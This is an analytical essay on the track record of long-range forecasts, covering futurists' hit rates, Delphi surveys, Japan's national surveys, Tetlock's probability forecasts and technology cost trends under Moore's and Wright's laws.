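Karnofsky called the writers' track record "fine". He thought Asimov quite impressive, Clarke pretty solid and Heinlein unserious. Luu thinks that futurists have mostly done badly and that Karnofsky made the numbers look better than they are.

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most of them had been too vague to score or had written mainly about dates still in the future. He could give percentages only to Kurzweil, the physicist Michio Kaku and the business writer Patrick Dixon, who each scored 10% or less. Luu found nobody on the list with a good record, so he added some people he remembered as having been right, but warned that choosing them this way could introduce bias. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who in 2004 had published a short list of predictions about computing.

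| Collection | Predictions judged | Horizon | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | 1,556 | Various, checked in the 1970s | Come true or in progress | Under half |
| Schnaars | Hundreds | From a few years to about twenty in his examples | Forecast proved accurate | About 20% |
| Albright, Kahn and Wiener's list | 100 | 33 years | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
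| Mullins, Kahn and Wiener's book | 32 | 10 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 37.5% |
| Mullins, all documents | 435 | 10 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 years | Partial credit for a tested system | 76% (average grade) |
| Arb Research, Clarke | 277 | About 30 years or more | Clearly right, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | 47% |
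| Arb Research, Asimov | 52 | About 30 years or more | Same | 44% |
| Arb Research, Heinlein | 60 | About 30 years or more | Same | 32% |
| Luu, Dixon | 79 | Mostly under 25 years | True as written | 10% |
| Luu, Kaku | About half of one book | Mostly to 2020, from 1997 | True as written | 3% |
| Luu, Yegge | 9 | Mostly 5 to 10 years | True as written, with half marks | 50% |

Luu and Arb report different success rates partly because they define success differently. Luu objects that near misses should count as failures. Counting all of Arb's near misses and ambiguous cases as failures would lower Clarke to 40%, Asimov to 35% and Heinlein to 28%. Luu accepts that all three would still score well above the futurists on his own list.

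Luu would go further and discard or mark as wrong many of the predictions Arb marked as right. One was only a string of questions in which Asimov wondered whether computers would make professional sport too predictable. Another was that the consequences of waste and pollution would become more apparent with time, which Luu sees as a trend that was already under way.

Other readers challenged individual verdicts when Karnofsky's article appeared, and Arb had offered to pay for every correction it accepted. Heinlein had predicted that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked this as right, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne military command post. One reader objected, and the member of Arb who had collected the data agreed to change the verdict to ambiguous, though the reader still thought the prediction was clearly wrong.

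Arb and the reader couldn't agree on another line of Heinlein's, from around 1950, that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, cash on delivery: "It's yours when you pay for it." Arb took this to mean commercial trips for ordinary customers and marked it wrong. The reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready as soon as somebody paid for it, and thought it was right. Arb's data collector replied that people pay cash on delivery for everyday purchases, so the customer in the metaphor could hardly be a government. On the reader's interpretation, the prediction was like an unfunded roadmap, because it depended on money that nobody provided.

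Some challenges would have raised a score. Asimov had predicted communication by laser beam, and a reader suggested that optical fibres should earn him some credit. Arb's collector refused, reasoning that Asimov was comparing lasers with radio and so must have meant beams sent through open air. The collector did agree that most of the entries were nothing like the clearly worded questions that forecasters now answer. These disputes have little effect on the overall rates, since reclassifying one prediction changes Heinlein's score by one or two points, but in the strictest group, reversing one verdict on Asimov would change his score by 17 points.

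Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about whom to study. Karnofsky chose his writers without checking how their predictions had turned out, beyond a brief search for suitable ones. But readers pointed out that science fiction that gets the future badly wrong may go out of fashion, leaving only writers with some foresight in the Big Three. They also noted that Asimov often appeared on television to talk about the future. Wikipedia's list has the opposite problem, because a futurist can become well known by being exciting rather than accurate. Neither group is a fair sample of people who make predictions, let alone people who make promises about their own work.

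Karnofsky and Luu's disagreement about difficulty is harder to resolve. Karnofsky gives people credit for boldness and thinks that getting about half of their non-obvious predictions right, as Asimov did, is a strong result. Luu replies that boldness deserves credit only if the bold predictions come true. Someone who makes many wild and many dull predictions, and is right only about some of the dull ones, hasn't shown foresight. Arb's difficulty ratings allow a rough check of this argument. It fits Heinlein very well, since 18 of his 19 correct predictions were among the easier ones, including that nobody would travel through time. It doesn't fit Asimov or Clarke, who did at least as well on the difficult predictions as on the rest.

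A high hit rate also doesn't prove foresight, because a forecaster can get one by predicting cautiously. The economist Bryan Caplan, another of Luu's additions, reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by waiting for someone to say something unrealistic and betting against it. Luu admires this but points out that it will never give early warning of a large change.

Luu and Karnofsky still disagree largely because they want to use the hit rate for different purposes. Luu is looking for forecasting methods he can trust, and he thinks the people who did well knew their subject in detail and examined their own mistakes. Karnofsky is arguing against the idea that long-range prediction is hopeless. He thinks that old forecasters were often right 40 to 50% of the time about interesting questions and looked foolish only because they had sounded so certain. He expects present-day forecasts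 about AI to do better because forecasters now work longer on them and state probabilities, but he thinks even a record like Asimov's would justify taking them seriously. Luu replies that a probability adds nothing if it is calculated from a guess, and that hit rates for vague statements can't be applied to precise ones.

Luu is right about the vague statements, and the three writers' overall scores are weak evidence of how often a precise, dated claim comes true. But Karnofsky's argument doesn't require a high hit rate. A one-in-three chance of something important enough is a good reason to prepare for it, though not to sign a contract that depends on the date.

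## Time horizon and forecasting method

The hit rates in these collections range from 3% to 80%. People often attribute such differences to how far ahead the forecasters looked and whether they relied on data or opinion. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect, mostly because forecasts that differ in horizon or method also differ in subject. If horizon and method were the main causes, anyone who heard a promise could discount it according to how far off the date was and how the promiser had arrived at it.

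### Success rates at different horizons

Mullins's firm has tested both explanations three times. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported on the first project. Of the nine forecast features it compared, only the horizon and the method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39% of the time and longer ones 14%, according to Kott and Perconti's summary.

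In 2012, Mullins extended the work to 1,055 checked forecasts and again found that short-range ones were more accurate, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). But her 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, which covered only forecasts of ten years or more, found no decline in accuracy as the time horizon lengthened.

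| Horizon | Fye and colleagues (technology) | Mullins, 2018 (all subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 years | 38–39% | Not covered |
| 6 to 10 years | 38–39% | 34% (16 of 47, all at ten years) |
| 11 to 20 years | 14% | 33% (42 of 128) |
| Over 20 years | Excluded as outliers | 36% (94 of 260) |

The two studies found roughly similar success rates for ten-year forecasts but different rates for the next ten years. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the true rate were 14%, Mullins should have found about 18 successes among her 128 forecasts, but she found 42.

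The choice of documents probably explains more of the difference in success rates than subject matter does. Although 71% of Mullins's forecasts were about population, the economy and other subjects besides technology, her technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, slightly more often than the rest. Open Philanthropy had picked the documents partly for their analytical rigour. Two NASA reports, in which the agency was partly forecasting its own work, supplied 65 forecasts, of which 34 succeeded. If all 65 were about technology, as seems likely, the remaining technology forecasts succeeded only 13 times in 63, or 21%, which is much closer to 14%.

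Forecasting skill also declined with the horizon in the 2018 study, although success rates stayed flat. The 30% rule gives longer forecasts a wider window, so they are more likely to succeed by luck. Mullins calculated that if an event were equally likely in any year of a 59-year span, a random guess would succeed 12% of the time for a ten-year forecast, 22% for twenty years and 32% for thirty. The ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as chance, while those for more than twenty years did only slightly better. The baseline is crude, but any similar one would rise with the horizon. In the study by Fye and colleagues, which used the same rule, the success rate fell with the horizon even though longer forecasts had wider windows.

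Longer-range forecasts therefore seem to be worse, though nobody can say by how much. The drop from 38% to 14% comes from one set of documents, and another set showed a much gentler decline.

### Early and late errors

Both studies found that events were about as likely to come early as late, but only events that happened have a date error. Mullins had one for 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis, and those events came about a year early on average. Most of the other 187 forecasts were of things that had not happened at all, which are the failures that matter most to someone waiting for a cure or a power station.

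Some of the early arrivals are also dubious. Mullins removed 12 forecasts from the analysis because their dates were wrong by more than 23 years. Nine of the predicted events had come early, including five that had already happened when the forecaster wrote. For example, forecasters predicted in 1964 that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had appeared in 1942, though the forecasters presumably had something more advanced in mind.

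### Trend data against expert opinion

In Mullins's results, forecasting methods based on data appear to do much better than the others. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Its last column gives the share of forecast events that happened, whether or not they happened when predicted, and excludes the outliers.

| Method | Successes | Success rate | Happened at all |
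|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends (continuing a measured series) | 38 of 80 | 48% | 67% |
| Qualitative trends (judging a direction of change) | 15 of 37 | 41% | 69% |
| Models (equations linking several quantities) | 41 of 109 | 38% | 59% |
| Gaming and scenarios (working through possible futures) | 40 of 133 | 30% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 33% |

If quantitative trends and expert opinion were equally accurate, a gap as large as 48% versus 16% would occur by chance about 1 time in 10,000. But that calculation assumes the forecasts are independent, and forecasts from the same report often share assumptions and fail together.

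The larger problem is that comparing the methods mostly means comparing a few documents. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a single report, published in 1964 by the research organisation RAND, and all 37 qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report. Accuracy also varied widely between documents that used the same method. Among those that made quantitative forecasts by continuing measured trends, a NASA report's forecasts were right 68% of the time, those in a United Nations projection of urban and rural population 43%, and those in a UN report on agriculture 20%. Without the NASA report, quantitative trend forecasts would have been right about 38% of the time, the same as forecasts from models.

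Forecasters also choose a method to suit the question. A demographer can extend a trend in city populations because governments have counted people for decades. RAND asked its experts about inventions that did not exist yet, so there was no comparable data to extend. Forecasts about those inventions would probably have had a low success rate whatever method RAND had used.

In Fye and colleagues' data, experts were the best at predicting whether something would happen, but in the 2018 data they were the worst. Only a third of the events they predicted in the 2018 data happened, and the dates of those that did were wrong by ten years on average. Because the result reversed when the documents changed, it is a poor guide to future forecasts.

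Mullins also tried to build a statistical model to predict a forecast's accuracy from its features. She tested combinations of up to four features, but none met her criteria, which included explaining at least 80% of the variation in accuracy. That is a very high standard, so weaker relationships may exist. Still, her data can't be used to look up a promise's reliability by its horizon and method.

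### How a Delphi survey works

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes how RAND used a Delphi survey to collect expert forecasts. In a Delphi survey, experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They don't meet, which is meant to stop a persuasive speaker from swaying the others and to make it easier for people to change their minds.

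Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 took part, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and war, each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

1. Members listed inventions and discoveries that they considered urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the replies into 49 items.
2. Members estimated how likely each item was to arrive in each of several periods. From these answers, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member saw a 50% chance of success. They then took the panel's median year and the range containing the middle half of the answers.
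3. The panel largely agreed on ten items, so Gordon and Helmer announced the consensus and invited objections. They chose 17 of the others for further work, reworded some of them, and asked members with unusual views for their reasons.
4. Members saw the majority opinion and the minority's reasons, then estimated the dates of the remaining disputed items again.

Forecasts could change greatly between rounds. In the second round, the median date for widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities was 2050. It moved to 2000 in the next round and to 1983 in the last, while the range containing the middle half of the answers shrank from 66 years to 20. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that rewording the question may have caused part of this shift. Some panel members had also changed between rounds. Even when a panel converges on a date, that date may be wrong.

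Gordon and Helmer used the panels' answers to assemble a picture of 1984 that included automatic translation and a permanent base on the Moon. Their picture of 2000 included a human landing on Mars and controlled fusion as a new source of energy. The population panel expected growth to fall below its past trend and put the world's population in 2000 at 5.1 billion, about a billion too low. The members of the space panel agreed closely about events in the next 15 years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, but American funding then fell and no one built a base.

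These are large misses, but Mullins's scoring rule suits Delphi surveys badly. A Delphi date is the year by which a typical panel member sees an even chance of success, so about half of the events should come later even if the panel's judgement is perfect. When a forecast gave a range, Mullins counted it as a success only if the event fell inside, but the range covered only the middle half of the panel's estimates. The forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, which Muehlhauser criticised as vague, gives a range of this kind. A success rate of 16% is still low, but the best achievable rate was probably well below 100%.

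### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest series of Delphi surveys. About every five years since 1971, the government has asked experts about developments up to 30 years ahead, according to *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* by the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP). NISTEP took over the series with that survey. Official reviews later checked which developments had happened. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for the first five surveys, roughly 20 years after each.

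| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The institute's overall figure of about 70% includes developments that were only partly realised. The average across the five surveys is 19% if only fully realised developments are counted. Which figure is fairer depends on what "partly" covers, and the graders may not have applied it consistently. The partly realised share rose from 36% to 63% between the first survey and the second, and it seems unlikely that the quality of the forecasts changed that much in five years.

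Both figures are based on whether a development had happened by the time of the review, not on whether the predicted date was right. A development that experts expected after 10 years could arrive after 19 and still count as realised, while one expected after 28 years could count as unrealised before it was due. The share of fully realised developments fell with every survey, which could mean that the experts became more optimistic or were asked about harder things.

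The surveys were also meant to influence what they predicted. The early ones were supposed to guide technology development, and the panels for the ninth worked from the question "what we should do from now onward", as NISTEP explains. When officials use a forecast to decide what to fund, it becomes more like a roadmap, and some of its predictions may come true partly because of the funding.

It is still difficult to judge whether old topics have been realised. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a new review of the fifth to seventh surveys. The reviewers searched public sources for evidence and sent experts a questionnaire about the topics they could not judge objectively. Experts therefore helped to make some of the forecasts and to judge some of the outcomes.

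Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared experts' answers when the Japanese survey repeated its questions in a second round. Opinions converged, especially about dates, and for around 20% of topics the expected date moved two or three years later. Seeing other people's answers may have made the experts slightly more cautious, but it will take many years to find out whether the later dates were more accurate.

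A much smaller study reported a better result. In a 1981 Delphi survey on mental health care, forecasters expected nine of 18 scenarios to happen and the other nine not to. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked the predictions 30 years later and found 13 of the 18 correct, or 72%, as Kott and Perconti report. Random guessing would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill. But random guessing may be too low a baseline. If all five errors were predicted events that did not happen, answering "no" to every scenario would have got 14 right. The forecasters also had to predict only whether each event would happen within 30 years, which is much easier than predicting the year.

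### Probabilities for events 25 years ahead

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, examined forecasts with explicit probabilities. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked specialists and well-informed generalists about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last forecast period ended in 2022. The questions were about changes to national borders and which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one test explosion. He and his colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, with a base rate of change between 5% and 25% over 25 years, because they thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to name the American president that far ahead.

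Giving probabilities for several horizons requires some arithmetic that people often get wrong. If an event has the same chance f in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Suppose a forecaster gives a country a 10% chance of testing a bomb in the next five years. If the risk stays constant, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Repeating the 10% estimate would be far too low, and adding 10% five times gives 50%, which is too high. A forecaster can therefore understand the next five years well and still give a bad 25-year forecast.

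The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster as forecasts reached further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the short-range forecasts. In *Exploring the limits on meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues argue that these results undercut the common beliefs that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy falls with longer time horizons. On time horizons, the results support only the narrower claim that the rate of decline depends on the subject.

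Even that conclusion rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have both tested and declared nuclear weapons since 1988. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired the bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war had broken out. They also acknowledge small samples, a rough definition of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for forecasters to think. The commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* notes that the study covers only two slow-moving topics.

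Still, one plausible reason distance mattered less for nuclear weapons is that a country usually needs years of visible work before it can test a bomb, and specialists know what to look for. The same may be true of some technologies. A promise for 25 years from now is easier to assess if outsiders can already watch the early steps than if it depends on a discovery that nobody has made.

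## Why predictions about computing do better than predictions about machines and materials

Albright's judges found Kahn and Wiener far more accurate about computers and communication than about anything else, and Kott and Perconti found a similar split in forecasts of military technology. Albright suggested that forecasters could extend a trend in computing, which by 1967 had been getting cheaper and more capable for years. If that is right, a dated promise about any technology deserves more trust when it rests on a measured trend.

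### Forecasts of the battlefield in 2020

Kott and Perconti studied 81 statements from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. The statements concern ground warfare, excluding nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Ten assessors gave 637 grades, and the average final grade was 0.76 out of 1, though it varied a good deal between categories.

| Category | Statements | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
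| Weapons aimed at visible targets | 9 | 0.50 |
| Weapons aimed at targets out of sight | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 19 | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Sensing and collecting information | 14 | 0.95 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |

The first four categories, which Kott and Perconti call physical, average 0.65. The other three, which they call informational, average 0.87. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they converted the grades into hits and misses. If half marks count as a hit, 30 of the 43 physical statements were hits (70%), as were 36 of the 38 informational ones (95%). If both groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would turn up about 4 times in 1,000 (P = 0.0044). If a hit requires more than half marks, the hit rates fall to 63% and 84%, and a gap that large would turn up more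 often, about 35 times in 1,000 (P = 0.035).

Both tests assume the statements are independent, but several overlap. Four of the 14 sensing statements are about small drones or networks of drones watching the battlefield, so one good guess about drones counted several times. Chance is therefore a somewhat more likely explanation than the P values indicate.

The physical group had its own disadvantage, because it included two pairs of contradictory predictions. One source predicted laser weapons on aircraft and another predicted none on any aircraft or ground vehicle, and two sources disagreed in the same way about electromagnetic guns. At most one prediction in each pair could be entirely true. But leaving out all four would raise the physical average only to between 0.67 and 0.72, still well below 0.87.

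The boundary between the groups is also blurred. Microwave weapons count as informational because they attack electronics, but a precision-guided mortar round counts as physical even though it depends on electronics to find its target.

There are better reasons to doubt the 0.76 itself. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' conditions, and one forecaster had discussed the uncertainties at length, so a high grade doesn't show that anyone confidently expected the result. Like their assessors, Kott and Perconti worked for the US Army, as the chief scientist and the director of its research laboratory, and they had an interest in finding that long-range research can be planned. They published in 2018, two years before the forecasts were due. Grading early could only hurt forecasts that something would arrive, but it helped the handful of forecasts that something would not.

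They also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed, although they consider such misses as serious as false alarms. They report that 72 of the 81 statements (89%) pointed to promising areas of active research, but fusion power could have passed that test for decades without supplying commercial electricity. Most of these problems affect both groups of predictions, so they cast more doubt on the overall score than on the gap between computing and machinery.

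### Moore's law and Wright's law

Extending a trend requires a rule for how it continues. The best-known one comes from Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel. In 1965 he expected the number of components on a chip to double every 12 months, and in 1975 he changed this to 24. The popular figure of 18 months split the difference, according to a presentation published by the Japanese industry association JEITA. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly for any technology whose cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

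cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. A μ of −0.10 means that costs fall by about 9.5% a year.

Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, depends on production instead of time:

cost of a unit = a × X^b

In this formula X is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first one, and b is negative if costs fall with experience. Each doubling of X cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^b, called the learning rate. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies the formula to parts of fusion plants, such as magnets and lasers.

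Battery packs for vehicles have a learning rate of 28%, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*. A pack that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour should therefore cost $72 after one doubling of cumulative production and $52 after two. Production has been growing by 60% a year, which means it doubles about every 18 months and the price falls by about 20% a year. The two laws therefore give the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate.

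Nagy, Farmer and colleagues found in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) that this was roughly true of most of the 62 technologies they studied. Wright's law forecast costs slightly better than Moore's. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction. But the laws have very different implications for a government. If Moore's law is the true cause, costs will fall whether or not anyone subsidises production, whereas if Wright's law is, somebody has to build the expensive early units before costs can fall.

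Nagy and colleagues also found that information technologies were "not special" in the shape of their trends. Beer became cheaper along the same kind of curve as transistors, but much more slowly. So if computing is easier to predict, it isn't because only computing follows a regular trend.

### How forecast error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how reliably such trends predict costs. For many past dates, they estimated a technology's rate of change from the previous five years and used it to forecast the technology's cost up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, covering 53 technologies, with actual costs.

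In their model, the logarithm of the cost moves each year by μ plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster uses m years of changes to look τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to:

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks. The second comes from misjudging the rate of change, an error that grows with each year of the forecast. With five years of data, the formula gives 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 30 for a ten-year one. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it is five times as large for the ten-year forecast. With 33 years of data, it is only about three and a half times as large.

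Actual squared errors were about twice what this simple version predicts, because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every horizon. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. This makes the method look better than it should, because a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

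Their forecast for solar modules, the panels themselves without installation, can now be checked. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and μ was about −0.10. The central forecast for 2023 is therefore:

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) = $0.30 per watt

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 cost of modules at $260 per kilowatt, or about $0.23 per watt after adjusting for inflation. The forecast of $0.30 was therefore roughly 30% too high, and if costs fell at the usual rate, modules reached that price two or three years early. This is very good accuracy for a ten-year forecast from a single formula. But with Farmer and Lafond's allowance for error, the 95% range for 2023 runs from $0.07 to $1.29, so even a substantial price rise would have been consistent with the model.

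### Computing is faster, not steadier

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more, whereas Albright's explanation suggests that computing should have unusually smooth trends. For a dated promise, though, what matters is how many years of delay a fluctuation causes. The table below starts from Farmer and Lafond's estimates for six technologies. Dividing the typical yearly shock by the rate of progress gives the number of years of progress that one bad shock would undo. The last column gives the delay if a product has to become ten times cheaper than the forecaster thought necessary.

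| Technology | μ | Typical shock | Years undone by one shock | Delay from a tenfold misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 5 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.8 | 5 years |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 4 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 23 years |
| Low-density polyethylene | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 23 years |
| Aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 4 | 115 years |

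Computing has only a modest advantage on the first of these measures, where polyethylene, a common plastic, does just as well, but it has an enormous advantage on the second. Someone who predicted in 1991 that soldiers would share live video could have badly misjudged how much computing it would take and still have been right by 2020. A similar mistake about the cost of a lightweight material could have made a prediction a century too early.

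Speed therefore probably explains more than steadiness does. It doesn't explain everything, because many of the physical forecasts had no trend to extend. For example, one of Kott and Perconti's sources forecast a combat vehicle that would manoeuvre without touching the ground.

### Experts who expected too little

In one study, trend models forecast the costs of energy technologies better than experts did, even though experts can draw on laboratory results that have not yet affected prices. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' earlier forecasts of 2019 costs for six technologies with forecasts from four trend models based on time or production. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often.

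For five of the six technologies, both methods predicted higher costs than those observed. Meng and colleagues attribute this to widespread policies and to social and market forces that changed the whole energy sector, so the six technologies were not really separate tests. The longest forecasts covered only ten years. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports the researchers' warning that models may not beat experts in most cases. There may be no data to put into a model for a technology that nobody has sold yet.

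Batteries are a more extreme example. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to a pack price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar power had done it. People who promise a breakthrough have reasons to name an early date, but an outside forecaster may find it safer to be too cautious.

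Experts may still be useful if they answer a different question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which researchers ask experts how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site, then look up how quickly costs fell for similar technologies. When the researchers checked the method against the history of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, its ranges overlapped actual costs by 83 to 100%. This is encouraging, but those three histories were already known when the method was devised.

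### Solar power and the official outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the same kind of error in forecasting solar power. In 2000 it expected the world to have 18 gigawatts by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The world added 593 gigawatts in 2024 alone.

The IEA repeated the mistake in its 2000 forecast in later editions. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares the agency's successive projections with actual installations. Each edition projected that yearly installations would stay roughly at their latest level. When installations grew, the next edition started from the higher level and again projected little change.

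Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University, writing in pv magazine, reviewed the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022. The agency was largely accurate about total energy demand but consistently underestimated solar power. Even in its most ambitious 2022 scenario, yearly solar additions peaked at 657 gigawatts in 2040, only about a tenth more than were added in 2024. The researchers favour a fully renewable energy system and expect far more solar power than the IEA does, but the past figures don't depend on those views.

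In the agency's defence, its scenarios assume particular policies, and governments often did more than it had assumed. Some inputs were also out of date. In its 2020 outlook, the agency raised its projections for renewables significantly just by revising their financing costs, as Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* explains. Neither point justifies repeating a flat line after so many years of growth. The 2025 outlook again has average additions of 540 to 650 gigawatts a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Solar growth must level off eventually, so that forecast could turn out to be right, but the agency's record on this question is poor.

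Stale data also explain much of the error in other official projections. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own model with about 570 scenarios from the kind of large energy and climate models that inform United Nations climate reports. More than 85% of the scenarios had higher solar costs in 2040 than the central forecast from Baumgärtner and Farmer's model. Many started from a solar cost that was already too high, and correcting it removed most of the difference.

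### Where trends broke

Nuclear power is the standard counterexample to the idea that experience always makes a technology cheaper. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of American nuclear electricity rose two- or threefold while solar modules became far cheaper. For several decades, experts' forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Experts were too optimistic about nuclear power and too pessimistic about solar power, and would have done better in both cases to take the existing trend seriously. Coal prices have fluctuated for 150 years without a trend to follow.

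A trend can also hide a part that isn't improving. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of wind turbines from the cost of installing and connecting them. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to put up. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall much below $35. They forecast $8 in 2050 for solar power, whose installation has become cheaper along with the panels.

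They tested the wind result by withholding the latest data and forecasting it, and the forecasts matched within statistical error. The solar figure is less certain because it assumes Moore's law. At recent growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, slower growth means costs fall more slowly, and the forecast for 2050 rises to between $12 and $15. *The structure of technological learning*, which examines equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that forecasts can differ greatly even with the same learning rate, depending, for instance, on whether forecasters assume that factories in one country benefit from experience gained in another.

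Other costs have fallen faster than their earlier trends implied. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching cargo into orbit has followed Wright's law almost perfectly, but that costs began to fall faster with experience around 2010. It forecasts a drop from about $3,800 per kilogram to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040, if the amount launched keeps growing at its pace since 2010. Rockets show that physical technologies can also follow measurable trends, though it is too early to check whether this trend leads to accurate dates.

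Even chip prices departed sharply from their trend in the 1990s. Quality-adjusted memory chip prices fell about 8% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 53% a year from 1995 to 1999, according to Flamm's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009). Extending the first trend for four more years would have predicted a 28% fall, but prices fell by 95%.

### The chip industry's timetable

Part of that acceleration was planned. In 1992 Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers, set out to cut the time between generations of manufacturing technology from three years to two. Producers and their suppliers drew up a roadmap listing the technologies each generation would need, when they had to be ready, and which unsolved problems could delay everything else. Hundreds of scientists and engineers worked on the roadmap, which covered the next 15 years, according to the National Research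 Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004).

The first official edition of the roadmap, in 1994, still assumed three years between chip generations. The next generation, with features of 250 nanometres, arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year pace. Companies elsewhere joined, and the international roadmap continued until 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

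Roadmaps normally miss their dates if nobody pays for the work. Here each company had a strong reason to pay, because a rival that kept to the schedule would reach the market first. Flamm notes that the industry had not acted on repeated calls to slow down and save money. Suppliers could also use the shared dates to see when their customers would want a new machine, and start developing it years in advance.

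*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how Moore and his associates promoted his law and established the roadmaps, partly because Intel couldn't keep up the pace unless other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. If so, its success is good evidence that an industry can keep to shared dates when its members commit money to them, but we can infer little from it about anyone's skill at forecasting.

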